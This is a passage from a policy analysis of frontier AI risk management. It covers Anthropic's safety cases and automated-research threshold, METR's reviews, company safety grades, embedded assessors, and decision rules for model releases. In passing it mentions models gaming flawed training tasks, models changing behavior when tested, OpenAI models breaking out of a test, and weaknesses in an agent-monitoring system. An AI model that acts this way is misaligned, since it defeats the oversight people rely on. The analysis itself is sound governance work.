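- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools check the training data and repair flawed tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. They also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behavior.
- **Containment.** The company secures both the isolated environment in which the model works and the research systems around it, keeps attacking them to find gaps, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents do.
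- **Monitoring.** Detectors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

A colleague from outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that undermines the case.

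The dissent report is the best idea, because it gives someone the job of doubting what everyone else assumes. The veto is useful too, though reviewers who read the same documents and work for the same company may well make the same mistake. The guidelines set no maximum acceptable risk, so a reviewer must still decide how strong an argument needs to be.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

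Anthropic has tried to quantify one danger, the automation of AI research. If AI does much of the work of building AI, developers could go from a safe model to a far more capable one before anyone has learned to control the new model.

The number concerns effective scale, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in method. A company that doubles its computing power and finds a method three times as efficient has increased effective scale sixfold. This growth compounds, so if effective scale would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would produce two years of growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

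In 2025 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for automated research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it brought two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the higher threshold meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. The company has since updated the threshold, and by August 2026 it was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Doubling a 9-fold rate is a much lower bar than 1,000-fold growth. The threshold still covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

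In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the Risk Report, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the public wording put the company on the safe side of a factor of two when the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

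METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the acceleration using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

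The table converts some of these figures into growth over a year in which 9-fold growth would have been normal. It assumes that benchmark scores rise by the same amount each time effective scale is multiplied by a given factor.

| Pace compared with before | Growth in one year | Source of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 11-fold | METR's lowest alternative analysis |
| 1.4 times | 22-fold | METR's estimate using all developers' models |
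| 1.9 times | 65-fold | METR's main estimate |
| 2 times | 81-fold | A doubling of the rate |
| 2.9 times | 585-fold | METR's highest alternative analysis |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. So whether progress counts as doubled can depend on whether one includes every cause of the acceleration or only AI.

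Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

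Counting forecasts makes sense because a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would find out a year late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company kept them out of METR's public assessment. Meeting the threshold also doesn't by itself require the company to pause, since it dropped that commitment in February.

### What METR could confirm

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times, with access that varied widely between reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticized the staff survey behind that conclusion.

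In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

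They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

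A conclusion that a model is safe because its abilities are limited won't hold for long as models improve. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, the main reason for calling them safe is also disappearing twice as fast. The company will then need stronger evidence about safeguards and alignment, the areas where Jurkovic and colleagues found its case weakest.

METR had much more access for its November work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

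Even so, the group was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the group agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

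METR could not confirm that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks carries over to messier real-world work. It also couldn't fully explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes every developer's models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, and METR had not reached a conclusion. Investors and regulators would both like to know how that computing is divided.

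Readers can check even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, since a rival that learned the methods might use them less carefully. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let elected officials see the evidence.

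Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. The internal data, which include unreleased models, do not fit that pattern. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed outsiders could be this far off, anyone who estimates the risk from public models alone should allow for a large error.

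### Scoring the companies' promises

Two groups have tried to compare how well developers manage risk. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and backed each of the 780 scores with quotes and reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already used in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

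Copying one another's best practices would help the companies least with estimating risk. Those practices combined would score 75% on risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed yet. These scores are low even for young companies, but they measure what the companies promised in writing, not what they do. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's new policy and Risk Reports.

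The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than the written frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
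| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost".

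The grades are informed opinion. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence under present conditions, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for that ban. The evidence ends on June 3, about five weeks before OpenAI's models broke out of a test. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so a good record of testing evidently did not guarantee that the tests were safe.

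### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

In a series where MIRI researchers give their own views, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks, as they stood in early 2025, and objected to the whole approach. The companies list the dangers they can foresee, set a threshold for each and prepare safeguards, but none of them estimates the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. By going ahead anyway, they imply that the risk they leave out is small, and they offer no evidence for that.

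One example is AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic's policy at the time acknowledged the danger but made no commitments about it, because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that this is backwards, since poor understanding is a reason to assume a higher risk. They would accept a supported claim that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion is below some percentage. They also argue that partial protection can be nearly useless against an intelligent opponent, who will look for the 1% of weaknesses that the developer missed.

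They attribute this to developers' strong incentive not to add up the risk. An honest total might alarm investors and lead politicians to ask whether the company should exist. Anthropic's August statement fits this account because its public wording was more reassuring than the company's private estimate.

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that an imperfect estimate is a better guide to a decision than none. In the earlier example, society gained from a $5 billion release only if the chance of disaster was below 0.05%. Suppose a developer's estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It can still go ahead if it estimates 0.001%, and it should stop if it estimates 1%. Only an estimate between 0.005% and 0.5% is too uncertain to settle the decision, and the developer then at least knows that it needs better evidence.

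A number also gives critics a specific claim to test. Because Anthropic had written down a factor of two, METR could compare it with the data and show that the public wording was misleading. No one could have done this if Anthropic had only promised to watch for "significant" acceleration.

Collman and colleagues agree with much of this. They want companies to publish probabilities even if the figures are guesses, and then improve them. They disagree with the companies about what to do while the guesses remain poor. The factor-of-ten rule works only if the developer knows how wrong its estimate could be. Suppose it adds up the risks from three known dangers to get 0.001%, but has missed a fourth with a risk of 1%. Its estimate is then too low by a factor of about 1,000, and the developer could not tell this from its calculation.

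The companies therefore need to allow explicitly for risks they have missed. Anthropic's August report addresses this in one of its eight claims, that its threat modeling is sufficient. Anthropic could test that claim by counting how often its models cause problems that none of its threat models covered. No existing test had revealed how persistent OpenAI's long-running model was, which suggests that Anthropic would find some cases. Rough estimates seem good enough for ordinary releases, where a surprise is usually small and reversible. For a model that could speed up the development of its successor, Collman and colleagues have the better argument, because the unknown part of the risk may be larger than the part anyone can calculate.

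### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can reduce bias in risk estimates by working inside a company, where the best evidence is. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. OpenAI then published its priorities for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

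On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

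NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers were disappointed because they think the program falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because the groups are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Assessors with limited access can still find serious problems. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents, as it stood on July 21. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Assessors who leave after a few weeks often can't tell whether the company has fixed the problems they found.

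Redaction need not be as heavy as it was in November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what METR noted in the report. But companies will probably guard evidence about how to speed up AI research more closely, because it is more valuable to rivals. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which at least lets readers discount its findings accordingly.

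Protecting the assessors' independence is harder. Few people have the skills for this work, and the companies they assess want to hire them. One member of METR's November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. METR also admits that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions. Assessors have a reason to soften their criticism as long as a company can choose them and decline to invite them back. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because the law gives them the right to see a bank's books.

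## How different decision rules judge the same release

A developer and its assessors can agree on every estimate and still disagree about what to do if they use different decision rules, which are methods for turning estimates into a choice. For example, one executive may want the best result on average, while another wants to rule out the worst possible result.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. It can release the model to the public, release it only to vetted users, or delay. These invented payoffs, in points, count the gains and losses to everyone.

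| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | +10 | −1,000 |
| Vetted release | +6 | −100 |
| Delay | +4 | −10 |

If the developer delays the release, the model can still do some good, because the developer can release it later. It can also do some harm, because staff may use it in the meantime or a thief may copy it. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 1%, the main rules produce these results.

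| Rule | Choice | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Vetted release | Every payoff and the chance of danger |
| Maximin | Delay | The worst outcome of each option |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Every payoff, and a full list of options and situations |
| Cap of 0.5 on expected harm | Delay | The harms and the chance of danger, but not the benefits |
| Marginal risk | Public release | Everything expected value requires, plus what rivals will do |
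| Robust decision-making | Depends on the goal | A range of plausible estimates, and a goal |
| Precautionary principle | Anything but public release | Whether the harm could be ruinous, and how good the proof of safety is |

### Expected value

To find an option's expected value, the developer multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If p is the chance of danger, public release is worth 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p. Vetted release is worth 6 − 106p and delay is worth 4 − 14p. When p is 1%, public release is worth −0.1, vetted release 4.94 and delay 3.86, so vetted release is best.

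Public release beats vetted release when 10 − 1,010p is greater than 6 − 106p, so p must be below 4/904, or about 0.44%. Above that, vetted release is the best option until p reaches 2/92, or about 2.2%, after which delay is better. If the developer's estimate of 1% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, any of the three options could be the best one.

This makes the rule easy to manipulate. An executive who wants a public release need only argue that the chance of danger is 0.4% rather than 1%, or that the benefit is just over 15 points rather than 10, and few outsiders could prove either figure wrong.

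Jones's model of growth and extinction and Bostrom's model of when to launch both use expected value, and both can justify large risks. But the same rule can also rule out very small risks when the possible loss is large enough. If a dangerous public release lost a million points instead of a thousand, the developer should release only if the chance of danger was below 0.0004%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible.

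*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to hacking. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the expected number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It scales the total according to who can use the model. To keep the added harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, vetting would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would get from a public release. The paper's figures are illustrative assumptions, and it doesn't claim that any existing vetting scheme does this well.

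The result in the invented example also depends heavily on how well vetting works. Vetting there cuts the harm only to a tenth. If it cut the harm to 1.5%, vetted release would lose 15 points in the dangerous case instead of 100, and it would beat delay as long as the chance of danger was below 29%, rather than 2.2%. A developer might therefore learn more by testing its vetting than by refining its estimate of p.

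### Worst cases and regret

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes two rules that don't use probabilities. One is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −100 and −10, and the −10 comes from delaying, so the developer delays. It would still delay if a safe public release were worth a million points, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes.

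Leonard Savage, another statistician, criticized this pessimism in 1951 and suggested the rule now called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same situation.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Vetted release | 4 | 90 | 90 |
| Delay | 6 | 0 | 6 |

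The developer picks the smallest number in the last column, so it delays. Delaying seems sensible when the chance of danger is 5%, but the developer would also delay if the chance were one in a billion.

Even without probabilities, users can disagree about which situations to list, and Dominitz and Manski warn that the decision can change markedly depending on the list. Suppose we add a situation in which criminals already have a similar model and defenders urgently need this one. In that situation, public release yields 0, vetted release −50 and delay −200. The largest regret from delay rises from 6 to 200, while the largest from vetted release stays at 90, so the developer now prefers vetted release. The new situation may be realistic, but it changes the decision no matter how unlikely it is.

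Even adding an option that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Suppose an executive proposes giving away the model's weights, for a gain of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 20,000 if it is dangerous. In the original two situations, this raises the regret of every other option if the model is safe. The largest regrets become 990 for public release, 94 for vetted release and 96 for delay, so the developer switches from delay to vetted release because of a plan it has rejected. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that this kind of reversal is very widespread with minimax regret. A board that uses the rule should agree on the list of serious options before anyone calculates regrets.

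### Caps and marginal risk

A cap works differently, because it first removes the options that are too dangerous and lets the developer choose among the rest. With a 1% chance of danger, the expected harm is 10 points from public release, 1 from vetted release and 0.1 from delay. A cap of 0.5 leaves only delay. (Saunders's tenfold margin gives the same result, since the expected benefit of vetted release is only about six times its expected harm.)

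The same cap would allow vetted release at a 0.5% chance of danger and public release at 0.05%. If the chance were above 5%, even delaying release would exceed the cap. A cap therefore also needs a provision for a model that is too dangerous to keep where it is, such as deleting it or moving it to a more secure site.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say the main advantage of a cap on risk is that it is tied directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold can catch harmless abilities or miss harmful ones. To keep companies from pushing the risk estimates down, they suggest asking different experts about each step toward a disaster, so no single expert controls the total. Because estimates are still poor, they would use caps to help set capability thresholds and inform decisions, but not to decide a release on their own.

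A company can also get around a cap on each release by splitting one release into several. For example, it could offer the model to half its vetted users this month and the other half next month, with an expected harm of 0.5 each time. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem. They used to limit three hazards separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly risks that differ by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

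AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping the existential risk each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month. Independent assessors with access like an employee's would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group calls a 1% monthly cap enormously high by the standards of aviation. Three companies that each stayed just under it would together create a risk of about 30% over a year. The group proposes a cap this high because, in its example, automating AI research at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, which it thinks the United States could cut to about 40% while staying ahead of China. It expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates and thinks a hostile government could misuse the system to punish a company it disliked.

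Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer that sees an 80% chance of a rival causing the same harm anyway counts only a fifth of it. At a 1% chance of danger, the three options are then worth:

- Public release: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9
- Vetted release: 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 20 = 5.7
- Delay: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 2 = 3.9

Public release had the lowest expected value when the developer counted all the harm, but it is now the best option. It stays best as long as the developer counts less than 44% of the harm.

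But this calculation discounts the harm and not the benefits. If a rival is about to release a similar model, people would also get most of the benefits anyway. Counting only a fifth of both divides every expected value by five, which makes vetted release best again. A developer could justify discounting the harm more than the benefits if, for example, its model were better for medicine than the rival's but no more useful to criminals. It should have to show such a difference, because the whole case for public release depends on it.

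Another weakness, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that nobody has settled what to compare a release with. The baseline could be a world without AI, one with today's models, or one that includes the models rivals may release next year. If every company uses the last baseline, each may be reckless partly because it expects the others to be. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a decision that rests mainly on marginal risk, so at least somebody else has to examine the baseline.

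### What it is worth to know more

All these rules treat the decision as final, but a developer can often learn more before it commits. If it could find out for certain whether the model was safe, it would release a safe model to the public and delay a dangerous one. At a 1% chance of danger, that plan is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. The best choice without the information is worth 4.94. The difference, 4.86, is the value of information, the most the developer should give up to get the answer.

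Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the developer delays when the test flags a model and otherwise releases it to the public, the plan is worth 8.22. The test is therefore worth 3.28, two-thirds of what a perfect test would be worth.

Suppose the test catches only half of dangerous models, perhaps because some of them recognize it and behave well. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still 0.56%, which is too high for public release. The developer would choose vetted release, as it would have without the test, unless the test raised an alarm. The test is therefore worth only 0.25. Information has value only if it can change a decision, so a test that dangerous models can easily pass is worth little.

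Economists distinguish two ways of learning about a technology, which *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls learning by doing and learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they use more of the technology, and by waiting when time reveals side effects or lets research catch up. Waiting postpones the benefits, but it lets a developer keep the option of stopping later, since nobody may be able to take back a dangerous technology once it has spread.

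A vetted release can combine the two. Suppose the developer gives vetted users access for the first tenth of the model's useful life, then releases it publicly unless it has seen a danger. If the model is safe, this yields 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.6. If the model is dangerous and the danger shows up in time, the developer withdraws it, losing 10 points from the vetted release and 9 from withholding the model afterwards. With a 1% chance of danger and a trial that always reveals it, the plan is worth 9.3, almost as much as knowing the truth at the start. But if the danger stays hidden, the loss is 910 points. At the same 1% chance, the plan beats a permanent vetted release only if the trial reveals a danger at least half the time.

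The same reasoning applies to businesses that buy AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that faster progress can make running a small trial or waiting more attractive than full adoption, because a better version is coming. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate well later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to guard against strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term choices as possible.

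People can use the idea of keeping options open to support opposite policies. A government that postpones regulation keeps the option of faster growth, but it may lose the option of containing a model whose weights a company publishes in the meantime. A developer can describe any release as an experiment, or any delay as a chance to learn, so it should have to name the result that would change its plan and show that it could still reverse course when that result arrived.

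### When experts can't agree on the odds

Calculating expected value or the value of information requires probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues at the RAND Corporation use the term deep uncertainty for cases in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. In their approach, robust decision-making, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails. They use a computer to run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common.

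*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan for 2030 went well over its expected cost in nearly 120 of 200 cases. The overruns came from a combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and a greater effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. When RAND added a check every five years, with corrections if supply fell too far behind demand, the number of costly cases dropped to about 30, and nobody had to agree on a climate forecast.

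The table applies a small version of the method to the AI release, varying the chance of danger and the size of all the harms. Each cell gives the expected values of public release, vetted release and delay, in that order.

| Chance of danger | Harms a fifth as large | Harms as first assumed | Harms five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 / 6.0 / 4.0 | 9.0 / 5.9 / 4.0 | 5.0 / 5.5 / 3.9 |
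| 1% | 7.9 / 5.7 / 3.9 | −0.1 / 4.9 / 3.9 | −40.1 / 0.9 / 3.5 |
| 5% | −0.5 / 4.7 / 3.7 | −40.5 / 0.7 / 3.3 | −240.5 / −19.3 / 1.3 |

Each option is best in three of the nine cases, so experts who disagree about the numbers could argue indefinitely about which is best. They may find it easier to agree on which options avoid net harm in most cases. Public release does net harm in five cases, delay in none, and vetted release in one, where the danger is both likely and very large. This suggests improving vetted release instead of abandoning it, for example by suspending access if early misuse is worse than the developer expected.

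The method needs no agreed probability, but somebody has to choose the range of assumptions and the goal. Delay succeeds in every case if the goal is to avoid net harm, but fails in every case if the goal is a gain of at least 5 points, which vetted release achieves in four. A user who wants a particular answer can also fill the table with mild or extreme cases, since every case counts equally. The water agency's managers and customers helped set its goals in workshops, which made such manipulation harder. A developer that ran the exercise alone would lack this protection.

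People have proposed these methods for AI, mostly in general terms. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post, argues for applying them to AI policy. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues more broadly that predictions can undermine trust when experts and officials are sure to be surprised. Developers still rely on capability thresholds, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for judging whether a model's overall risk is acceptable are underdeveloped.

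### The burden of proof

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) presents a version of the precautionary principle in which people who propose an action that might severely harm the public must show that it is safe, unless scientists are already nearly certain that it is. Under this rule, the developer in the invented release would have to prove that the model was safe before making it public, and an estimate of 99% would hardly count as proof.

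The standard objection to the principle is that doing nothing has dangers too, so a strict version forbids every option. In the example, delay can lead to a loss of 10 points, and nobody has proved that it won't. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the same objection to a halt in AI development.

Taleb answers by reserving the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. If only the loss of 1,000 points counts as ruin, the principle forbids public release, but the developer can still weigh vetted release against delay in the ordinary way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a similarly narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which governments should also choose the cheapest ways of reducing the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that Sunstein's principle would justify regulating AI even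 without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

The narrow version is much more useful, but people can still use it to argue for or against a release. An opponent can describe almost any harm as a possible first step toward extinction. A developer can reply that the real threat of ruin is a model built recklessly by a rival, and that delay makes ruin more likely. When both sides can plausibly argue that the other's choice could lead to extinction, the principle doesn't settle who has the burden of proof, and they have to compare probabilities.

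### Deciding before the case arises

A developer could largely avoid bending its decision rule to favor a release by choosing the rule, and the numbers in it, before it has a model to sell. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. However, a developer that sticks to a fixed rule will miss some good decisions it could have made with more flexibility.

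Suppose some of a developer's models have a 1% chance of being dangerous and the rest have a 0.1% chance. With perfect judgment, the developer would give the riskier models a vetted release and make the others public. But suppose commercial pressure always leads it to believe the risk is low, so it releases every model to the public. A fixed rule of giving every model a vetted release instead would gain 5.0 points on each riskier model and lose 3.1 on each of the others, so the rule is better if more than 38% of the models are riskier. If the developer's judgment were sound, deciding case by case would always be at least as good as the fixed rule.

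Rules also do badly when circumstances change in ways their authors did not foresee. Vetted release, for example, would be a mistake if defenders suddenly needed a model everywhere at once. Sometimes a rule's authors may not be able to tell whether anyone can obey it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a pair of promises based on the AI Futures Project's figures, a monthly cap on risk and a 12-month limit on total delay. To keep under the cap, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the estimated pace, with all computing power going to safety, this takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can keep both promises.

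In one of Gan's plans, the developer puts all its computing power into safety first and then follows its usual path. The plan needs research to be up to 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These results depend on judgments about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in this way. A government that promised both the cap and the deadline might have to break one of them when the danger was greatest.

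A rule can instead specify in advance how it will change. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that a fixed tax on research up to a hard limit gives the best guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns about the dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's later model, which includes learning by waiting, supports an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence of safety comes in. The cap stops a company that cares too little about harm to other people from expanding faster than the regulator allows, while still letting a company slow down if it privately learns of a danger.

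Of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee in that model, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. Anthropic's old promise to pause failed this test, because the company no longer wanted to keep it once the thresholds came near. The result assumes that the regulator can stop a company from exceeding the limit, but a developer that sets its own limit can raise it without new evidence of safety.
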